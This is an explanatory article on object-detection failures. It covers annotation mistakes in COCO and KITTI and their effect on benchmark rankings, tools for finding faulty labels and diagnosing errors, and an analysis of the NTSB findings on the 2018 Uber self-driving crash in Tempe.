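Detectors trained on the corrected labels score lower on COCO's own test but higher on the other three. The gains are small, and a difference of half a point could be chance, but they appear on all three tests. A team relying on the original COCO test would have discarded the better training labels.

In 2024, Singh and colleagues found a larger benefit for outlines. They produced COCO-ReM, a version of COCO with sharper outlines and 1.09 million annotated objects in the training images, up from 860,000. A detector trained on it learned faster than the same detector trained on the original COCO, and roughly matched one three times its size. Part of the advantage may again come from training and testing on outlines made in the same way.

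### Test scores on corrected annotations

Mistakes in the test labels change the score even if the detector stays the same. If annotators left out 40 percent of the objects in a test set at random, a perfect detector would still find every object, but four in ten of its boxes would count as false alarms. Its precision would be about 0.6 at every level of recall, so its AP would be about 60 out of 100. If annotators instead tend to skip certain kinds of objects, a detector that has learned to skip them too can score higher than the perfect one.

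Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors against both sets of labels. The first three in the table are open-vocabulary detectors, and the other three were trained on each dataset's original labels. The new labels include only objects whose class at least 80 percent of the voters agreed on.

| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, new | KITTI, original | KITTI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
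| YOLOv8-World v2 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

On COCO every detector scores lower, because the new labels include many small objects that detectors miss. Grounding DINO's score falls from 40.1 to 28.0 on small objects but stays at about 73 on large ones. Some of the drop comes from a change in the scoring rules. COCO's standard scoring ignores detections inside a "crowd" box, but under the new labels a detector must find every book on a shelf separately. The researchers do not report AP with these groups excluded. The effect on the average is limited, however, because "book" is only one of 80 equally weighted classes.

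Adding missing objects also lowered scores on COCO-ReM, although scores rose overall. For four strong models, Singh and colleagues measured an average outline AP of 49.6 on the original labels and 57.3 after sharpening the outlines. Importing missing objects from LVIS then reduced the average to 55.6. The sharper outlines made almost no difference at a minimum IoU of 0.5 but a large one from 0.75 upwards. Models had been losing points on COCO's coarse outlines when they traced objects more precisely than the annotators had.

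Small errors in the test boxes can change which lidar detector ranks first. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates the size of such errors from a limited number of driving sequences. The researchers added random errors of that size to the test labels of Argoverse 2 and scored the detector VoxelNeXt again. Its scores dropped by more than the margin by which it had once led the benchmark. The researchers expect similar errors in training data to do comparable harm, but they did not retrain a detector to check.

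### The opposite results on KITTI

On KITTI, the open-vocabulary detectors improve, while RT-DETR loses 51 points. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the improvement to the missing boxes. Grounding DINO had found many cars that KITTI's annotators had left out, and these detections count as correct under the new labels.

Recovering missing objects probably explains only part of the improvement. It should raise AP at loose and strict IoU minimums alike, whereas better-fitting boxes mainly raise it at strict ones. Grounding DINO gained 6 points at an IoU minimum of 0.5 (from 51.3 to 57.3) and 15 points at 0.75 (from 29.5 to 44.8). Its AP on large objects, few of which were missing, also rose from 36.2 to 67.5. The two groups of annotators seem to have drawn boxes differently, perhaps around partly hidden cars, and the new boxes are closer to those Grounding DINO learned to draw from other data.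 Leaving out objects on which voters disagreed also helped. Grounding DINO's overall AP is 39.4 with a minimum agreement of 80 percent and 34.5 with a minimum of 50 percent.

Much of the difference between the two sets of labels comes from a changed labelling rule, because only the new set covers KITTI's "don't care" regions. In the validation images, 2,527 objects with at least 80 percent agreement had no original box, and 1,863 of these are in such regions. Unless the training program ignored the regions, RT-DETR learned to treat distant cars there as background, which lowers its score on the new labels. Its score on small objects falls from 76.2 to 13.2.

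The "don't care" rule cannot explain the whole drop, because RT-DETR also falls from 80.2 to 44.4 on large objects. Differences in how the annotators drew boxes or applied the classes are a likely cause here too. The same design gained 34 points on the new labels after training on them, so it can do the task as the new annotators define it. The researchers did not score the detectors with the "don't care" regions excluded, so the rule's share of the 51-point fall is unknown.

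The researchers describe the rankings as largely stable, which is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC but not for KITTI, where Grounding DINO moves from fourth place to first. On COCO and Pascal VOC, most detectors do poorly on the same small objects, so their scores fall together and wide gaps between them remain. The order may still change where scores are close. On COCO, YOLOv8-L overtakes RT-DETR-L, which had been 0.7 points ahead.

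Singh and colleagues compared fifty detectors, many with similar scores, and found that correcting the labels often reversed their rankings. Models that build outlines from queries, as detection transformers do, overtook models that first predict a box and then an outline inside it. The query-based models produce visibly sharper outlines, but scores based on the original labels could not reflect this. Corrected labels therefore matter most for the comparisons researchers care about, between leading models whose scores differ by a point or two.

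### How software finds suspect annotations

Re-annotating a large dataset by hand is expensive, so several methods use a detector to decide where people should look. The detector processes the annotated images, and software compares its boxes with the labels. A detection without a matching label may be an object that the annotators overlooked, or one whose box or class is wrong. It may also be an ordinary false alarm. The methods differ in how they rank these cases for human review:

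- Confidence ranking puts the unmatched detections with the highest confidence first.
- Loss inspection looks for boxes on which the detector's loss is unusually high.
- ObjectLab estimates the quality of the labels in each image. In this test, the researchers multiplied the detector's confidence by a score for how poor the image's labels seem.
- MetaDetect trains a second model to predict whether a detection is correct, and flags unmatched detections that this model considers correct.

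Penquitt and colleagues tested these methods on the real mistakes they had found with their new labels. The table shows the COCO results in percent. F1 combines precision and recall as $2PR/(P+R)$, and each ranking method uses the cut-off that gives it the highest F1.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unmatched detections | 2.1 | 98.3 | 4.1 |
| Confidence ranking | 37.9 | 51.1 | 43.5 |
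| MetaDetect | 29.5 | 32.8 | 31.1 |
| ObjectLab | 34.5 | 27.9 | 30.8 |
| Loss inspection | 13.9 | 31.1 | 19.2 |

The 5,000 images contain about 24,200 mistakes by the loose criterion. Reviewing every unmatched detection would mean checking about 1.1 million boxes. With confidence ranking, people would check about 32,600 boxes and find 12,400 mistakes, about half the total. If 11 people voted on each box, and their votes together took COCO's average of 21 seconds, this review would take about 190 hours, compared with about 830 for the thorough search alone.

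The simplest ranking also had the highest F1 on the other three datasets, but its lead depends on the set-up. Loss inspection works only with a certain type of detector, so it had to use a Cascade R-CNN, which is much weaker on COCO than the Grounding DINO used for the other results. When all methods used the Cascade R-CNN, ObjectLab had the highest F1 on COCO, at 27.9, compared with 24.8 for confidence ranking. If only mistakes on tall objects with strong agreement are counted, MetaDetect leads on three of the four datasets, most clearly on KITTI, with 40.7 against 28.8. For COCO's full set of mistakes, choosing a better detector helped more than choosing a better method.

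### Artificial and real mistakes

The specialised methods look much better on mistakes that researchers have planted. Penquitt and colleagues deleted some labels, changed the class of others and invented boxes where there was no object, then trained a network to find these changes from the image, the altered labels and a detector's output. On artificial mistakes, their method beat confidence ranking and loss inspection on Pascal VOC and COCO by every measure except precision on COCO. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) describes a method that typically recognised more than 90 percent of missing and invented labels on farming images in which its developers had altered 5 to 20 percent of the annotations.

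Methods for finding faulty labels perform far worse on real mistakes. In their study of pedestrian labels in KITTI, Penquitt and colleagues found that even the best method they tested missed up to 66 percent of the faulty ones.

One likely reason is that a program that deletes labels at random will delete many boxes around large, clear objects, which any detector still finds with high confidence. People instead overlook objects that are small, half hidden or in a crowd, and detectors have trouble with these too.

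Real annotation mistakes can be much rarer than those planted to test an error-finding method, and a larger share of the method's alarms is then false. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) reports this for a method that compares the appearance of labelled objects. The method reliably finds wrong class labels but often misses shifted boxes, because a slightly shifted crop of a dog still looks like a dog.

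### Limits of correction by models

A detector can only propose a missing box where it detects an object, so objects that both it and the annotators miss stay unlabelled. The problem is worse if the detector was trained on the labels it checks. In the example with near and distant cars, it would give an unlabelled distant car a confidence of 0.25, putting the car far down the list. A detector trained on other data has not learned from these missing labels, but it has its own labelling tendencies, as Grounding DINO's boxes on KITTI suggest.

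Automatic correction can also damage good labels. FMG-Det repairs boxes by using Segment Anything (SAM), a predecessor of SAM 3, to outline the object at a given place and CLIP to check that the outline fits the class. The method scored up to 43 points higher than ordinary training on noisy boxes but 1.6 points lower on clean ones, even though it keeps the original box whenever the repaired one differs too much.

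People therefore still have to check the results, especially in test data. For COCO-ReM, Singh and colleagues inspected every outline that SAM had redrawn in the validation images and corrected nearly 900 of about 36,800. The failures were concentrated in a few classes, such as beds, bicycles and scissors, so the average error rate of 2.4 percent understates the problem in those classes. They also reviewed about 2,500 confident detections of possible missing objects and accepted only 1,056. The training images, which contain more than a million objects, went through only the automatic steps.

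## How the causes combine and how to tell them apart

A bear on grass can expose two of the four causes at once. If every training photograph of a bear includes snow, bears on grass are a coverage gap. The same training set also contains a spurious correlation between bears and snow, and a detector that relies on it gives the wrong answer when a bear is on grass.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put most of the overlap into one formula. They describe an image by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$, such as the shape of the animal, and its attributes $a$, such as snow. The probability of class $y$ is then

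$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\times\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\times P(y)$$

The middle factor is above 1 when an attribute, such as snow, appears with a class, such as bears, more often than with similar-looking objects in general. Rare variants and spurious correlations both distort this factor, and the training data can't determine the factor's value for an attribute that is absent from them. A rare class has a small $P(y)$. The formula has no term for annotation mistakes because it assumes the labels are correct. Wrong labels can distort all three factors, since a model learns them from labelled images.

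Yang and colleagues tested classifiers on 12 datasets, six of which have more than one of these problems. Waterbirds, for example, has a spurious correlation, an uneven mix of backgrounds and an uneven mix of classes. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods and found that the methods helped with some kinds of shift but not others, so a team that misdiagnoses the problem can end up choosing a method that doesn't help.

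Changing the training set can separate the effects of scarcity and correlation. Suppose it has 950 bears on snow, 50 bears on grass, 50 dogs on snow and 950 dogs on grass. Collecting ten times as many photographs in the same proportions gives 500 bears on grass, which are no longer rare, but snow remains just as good a clue that the animal is a bear. Deleting photographs until each combination has 50 removes the clue and leaves bears on grass as scarce as before. Comparing models trained on the two sets shows which problem matters more, although having only 200 photographs also makes the second model worse.

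Researchers have measured some of the links between the causes. A gap and a rare case differ by degree, but going from a few examples to none can make a large difference, as Roder and Schweighofer's test on Waterbirds showed. Most of the objects missing from COCO's annotations are small, and in Li and colleagues' street images children had smaller boxes than adults. This suggests that annotators overlook children more often than adults, but confirming it would require a count of missing boxes by age group. The evidence that missing combinations make models rely on context comes mainly from classifiers.

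### Sorting errors by type

A common first step in diagnosis is to sort a detector's errors by what went wrong in the output. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) defines six types of error. To measure how much each type lowers AP, the program corrects every error of that type, leaves the others alone and computes AP again. The table shows the gains for Mask R-CNN on COCO, where the model's AP before any correction is 61.7 at a minimum IoU of 0.5.

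| Error type | What the detector did | AP gained by correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | placed the box well but chose the wrong class | 3.3 |
| Localization | chose the right class, with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Both | chose the wrong class, with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Duplicate | drew a second box on an object it had already found | 0.2 |
| Background | drew a box with an IoU below 0.1 with every object | 4.1 |
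| Missed | left an object undetected, with no classification or localization error to explain it | 7.0 |

The separate gains add up to 22.0 points, but the detector is 38.3 points short of 100. The totals differ because correcting several error types together raises AP by more than the sum of the separate gains. Earlier programs corrected one type after another, which Bolya and colleagues found exaggerates the importance of the types corrected last. The gains also depend on the minimum IoU. At 0.9, correcting localization errors raises AP by 55.1 points, because most boxes are not tight enough to meet that minimum.

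An error's type describes how the output differs from the annotation, and several causes can produce the same difference. Sometimes the annotation is wrong and the detector made no error. Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's most confident errors on COCO and traced 50 of the top 100 background errors and 30 of the top 100 localization errors to bad annotations. One cause can also produce several types of error. In *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* (2022), correcting badly placed training boxes greatly reduced localization errors, as one would expect, but also reduced the number of missed objects.

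According to the survey *Black-box Error Diagnosis in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2022), TIDE by design ignores image properties that were not used in training. Engineers can therefore run it on any dataset without extra annotation, but the results contain no information about weather, light or surroundings.

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) identified which step inside Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet caused each missed detection. On COCO, the classifier caused 77.5 percent of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94 percent of RetinaNet's. The step that adjusts the edges of the box caused at most 2.5 percent. Even most of the misses that TIDE counts as localization errors came from the classifier. In one example, the detector had a well-placed box but deleted it in favour of a badly placed one with higher confidence.

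The same faulty step can have different underlying causes. A classifier may mistake a wheelchair user for background because the training data contained too few wheelchair users, or because annotators left many of them without boxes. Miller and colleagues also tested the detectors on pictures that a robot took while a person turned objects in front of it, and the classifier mostly confused one class with another. They infer that the training data lacked such viewpoints, which is plausible, but they did not test this by adding the missing views and retraining.

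### Searching for groups with many errors

Other tools look for what the failures have in common. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of method. Some cluster the failures and then describe each cluster. Others tag every object, for example as "night" or "partly hidden", and then look for combinations of tags with many errors. *VISLIX* (2025) describes a clustering method that compares detected objects and their surroundings. In one false detection of three barrels, the wider view showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably explains the error.

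*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of suspected conditions, such as "bicycle at night", which language models generate from general knowledge and from descriptions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits a condition. Because a high error rate in a group may result from how the group was formed, the program keeps a condition only if errors become more frequent as the score rises. On a benchmark of failures grouped by experts, precision among the ten highest-ranked results was 0.73, against 0.63 for earlier methods. The benchmark is easier than real use because its developers replaced all the detector's errors outside the expert groups with correct answers.

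Engineers who search through many groups of objects will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a detector misses 10 percent of objects everywhere, and engineers examine 400 separate groups of 20 objects. About 17 groups will show a miss rate of 25 percent or more, although the detector is no worse on them than on the others. Engineers should therefore test the detector on new images of a suspicious group before they act on the result.

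If the high error rate persists, developers know where the detector fails but not why. A group such as "wheelchair users at night" could have a high miss rate because of any of the four causes.

### Diagnosing one missed wheelchair user

Suppose a detector is tested on recordings from a car, and the scoring program reports that the detector missed a wheelchair user crossing a road at night. The detector labels everyone "pedestrian" and uses a confidence threshold of 0.5.

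The easiest check is to look at the annotation and the detector's raw output. For example, the annotator may have drawn a box of 60 by 100 pixels around the person, while the detector drew one of 100 by 130 pixels around the person and the wheelchair. The IoU is then 6,000/13,000, or 0.46, and the program counts a miss even though the car would have braked. This suggests an annotation problem, probably unclear instructions. If several careful people cannot find anyone in the image, too little light reached the camera, and none of the four causes is needed to explain the miss.

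Suppose instead that the annotation is correct and the detector's best box on the person has a confidence of 0.38. The test label then did not cause the error, but the training labels still could have, especially if the same team drew both sets under the same instructions.

The engineers next search the training data for similar cases. Finding none suggests a coverage gap, and finding a handful suggests a rare-case failure. If they find hundreds of different wheelchair users, all correctly boxed, scarcity is unlikely, and the cause may be a spurious correlation with the surroundings or a network that is too small. Many wheelchair users without boxes would suggest annotation mistakes.

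The answer depends on what counts as similar. The data might contain 500 wheelchair users by day and 50,000 people walking at night, but nobody in a wheelchair at night. Whether that is a gap depends on how well the network combines what it learned from the two groups, which counting examples cannot show. The search can also miss the most unusual examples, and engineers usually cannot search the images used to pretrain the backbone. Suppose instead that they find 20 wheelchair users at night, but only 12 have boxes. Scarcity, annotation mistakes or both could then have caused the error.

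Changing one factor at a time tests what the detector responds to. The National Academies recommend "mutation tests" of this kind, which alter the background or other details that should not matter. The engineers could edit the image or, better, film the same road again with volunteers. Suppose the detector's confidence is 0.95 for a person walking by day, 0.85 for a wheelchair user by day, 0.80 for a person walking at night and 0.38 for a wheelchair user at night. The wheelchair alone lowers the confidence by 0.10 and darkness alone by 0.15, but together they lower it by 0.57. The detector therefore has trouble with the combination, as one would expect if such examples are scarce.

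If confidence rises sharply when the same person appears on a pavement instead of the road, the detector relies on context. A shortage of training images of wheelchair users on roads could cause that reliance, so the test does not rule out a coverage gap. If confidence rises only in brighter light, the detector may lack night-time training images, or the dark image may contain too little information. If the images are edited, the detector may also react to traces of the editing. A single scene can mislead, so the engineers should repeat the test on several dozen scenes.

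Retraining is the most expensive and most informative step, but it can mislead engineers who try only one remedy. Suppose the 20 wheelchair users resemble 12 background objects, such as parked bicycles and bins, and the network has seen too few examples to tell them apart at night. If 8 of the 20 wheelchair users have no box, only 12 of the 32 examples count as pedestrians in training. By the same reasoning as for missing boxes, the confidence settles at 12/32, or 0.38. The table shows what the confidence would be after each repair, assuming that additional images teach the network the difference but have the same share of missing boxes.

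| | Original number of images | Enough images to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent of boxes missing | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| All boxes present | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Either correcting the labels or adding images raises the detector's confidence above 0.5. A team that tries only one repair will therefore blame the fault it fixed, whether bad labels or scarce images. Training all four versions, with and without each repair, shows that neither fault would have caused the miss without the other.

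Two controls make the result more reliable. Retraining several times on the unchanged data shows how much the confidence varies by chance. Adding the same number of night-time images without wheelchair users shows whether the detector needed more examples of wheelchairs or just more night-time images. The engineers should test every version on wheelchair users who do not appear in the training images. At first, they should also keep the backgrounds of the new images similar to the old ones, because new surroundings could also weaken a spurious correlation. If performance improves only when they vary the backgrounds, context was probably part of the problem. If no version helps, the remaining likely causes are the size of the network and the quality of the image.

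A team investigating a single missed object may reasonably stop once it finds a fix that works on new images, even if it cannot say exactly how much each cause contributed.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

This procedure needs evidence that is seldom available for real failures. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with an experimental automated driving system and a human operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the system's data to reconstruct its decisions. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

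| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar, as in all later rows) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
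| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system detected something almost six seconds before the crash, so this was not a simple missed detection. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it kept changing the class it assigned to her. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore kept treating the woman, who was steadily crossing the road, as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane.

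A correct classification might not have been enough, because Uber's design gave pedestrians no goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The omission was a design assumption that Uber's experience contradicted. By the time of the crash, its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had reported meeting people who crossed there or elsewhere between crosswalks.

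The lost seconds mattered because a car at speed $v$ and distance $d$ needs a deceleration of $v^2/2d$ to stop in time, which grows quickly as the distance shrinks. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away at 20 metres per second, so 2.7 m/s² would have been enough. At 1.2 seconds, it had about 22 metres left and needed about 8.5 m/s², more than the 7 m/s² that the software allowed.

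Several faults were unrelated to perception. When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, a precaution Uber had added against false alarms. It was then designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, so it planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

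The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn and did little to check whether operators were paying attention.

The record does not connect the changing classifications to any of the four causes. The NTSB does not describe the training images or their labels. People pushing bicycles may have been rare in the data, or absent from its night-time scenes. Annotators may have labelled some of them as cyclists and others as pedestrians. The classifier may have learned to associate pedestrians with crosswalks. One sentence in the NTSB's report links the missing "pedestrian" label to the absence of a crosswalk, but that sentence also covers the faulty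 path prediction, and the investigators present no test of how the location affected the classifier.

A later simulation does not show why the old classifier failed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. But Uber had changed how the system combined sensor data and how it predicted paths, and had made other changes that the report does not specify. To find the cause, engineers would need the old classifier's training data and a series of tests that changed one thing at a time.

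### Expecting errors, and the limits of redundancy

The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect" and that the rest of the system must allow for this. They recommend that a car keep a very large distance from any unfamiliar object that seems able to move. Uber's software instead treated objects classed as "other" as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

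Redundancy, such as a second detector or sensor, is another defence, but it works much less well when both parts fail in the same conditions. Suppose two detectors each miss half of the people in one difficult condition, which makes up 1 percent of encounters, and 0.5 percent of people otherwise. Each misses about 1 percent overall. If their errors were completely independent, both would miss the same person in about 10 of 100,000 encounters. But even if they are independent within each condition, the number is

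$$100{,}000\times(0.01\times0.5^2+0.99\times0.005^2)\approx252$$

The difficult condition accounts for 250 of these. Training on the same images, or on images with the same labelling mistakes, could easily create such a condition. Miller and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, despite their different designs, lost objects at similar steps when tested on the same data. This suggests that the detectors share weaknesses, although it does not show that they missed the same objects.

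Using different sensors removes some shared causes of error. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it less than it affects a camera. But Abrecht and colleagues point out that data from different sensors often comes from the same distribution of scenes. If a company's cars rarely met wheelchair users at night, its camera and lidar recordings will both contain few of them.

A simpler safeguard is a rule that slows the car for any solid object moving towards its path, whatever its class. In Tempe, the lidar had detected an object 5.2 seconds before the impact. Such a rule would cause more false alarms, however, and Uber had suppressed braking because it feared them.

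Backup systems can also interfere with each other. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible partly because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for the brakes so both systems could run together.

A human supervisor's errors have different causes from a detector's, but they also depend on how well the system works. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.
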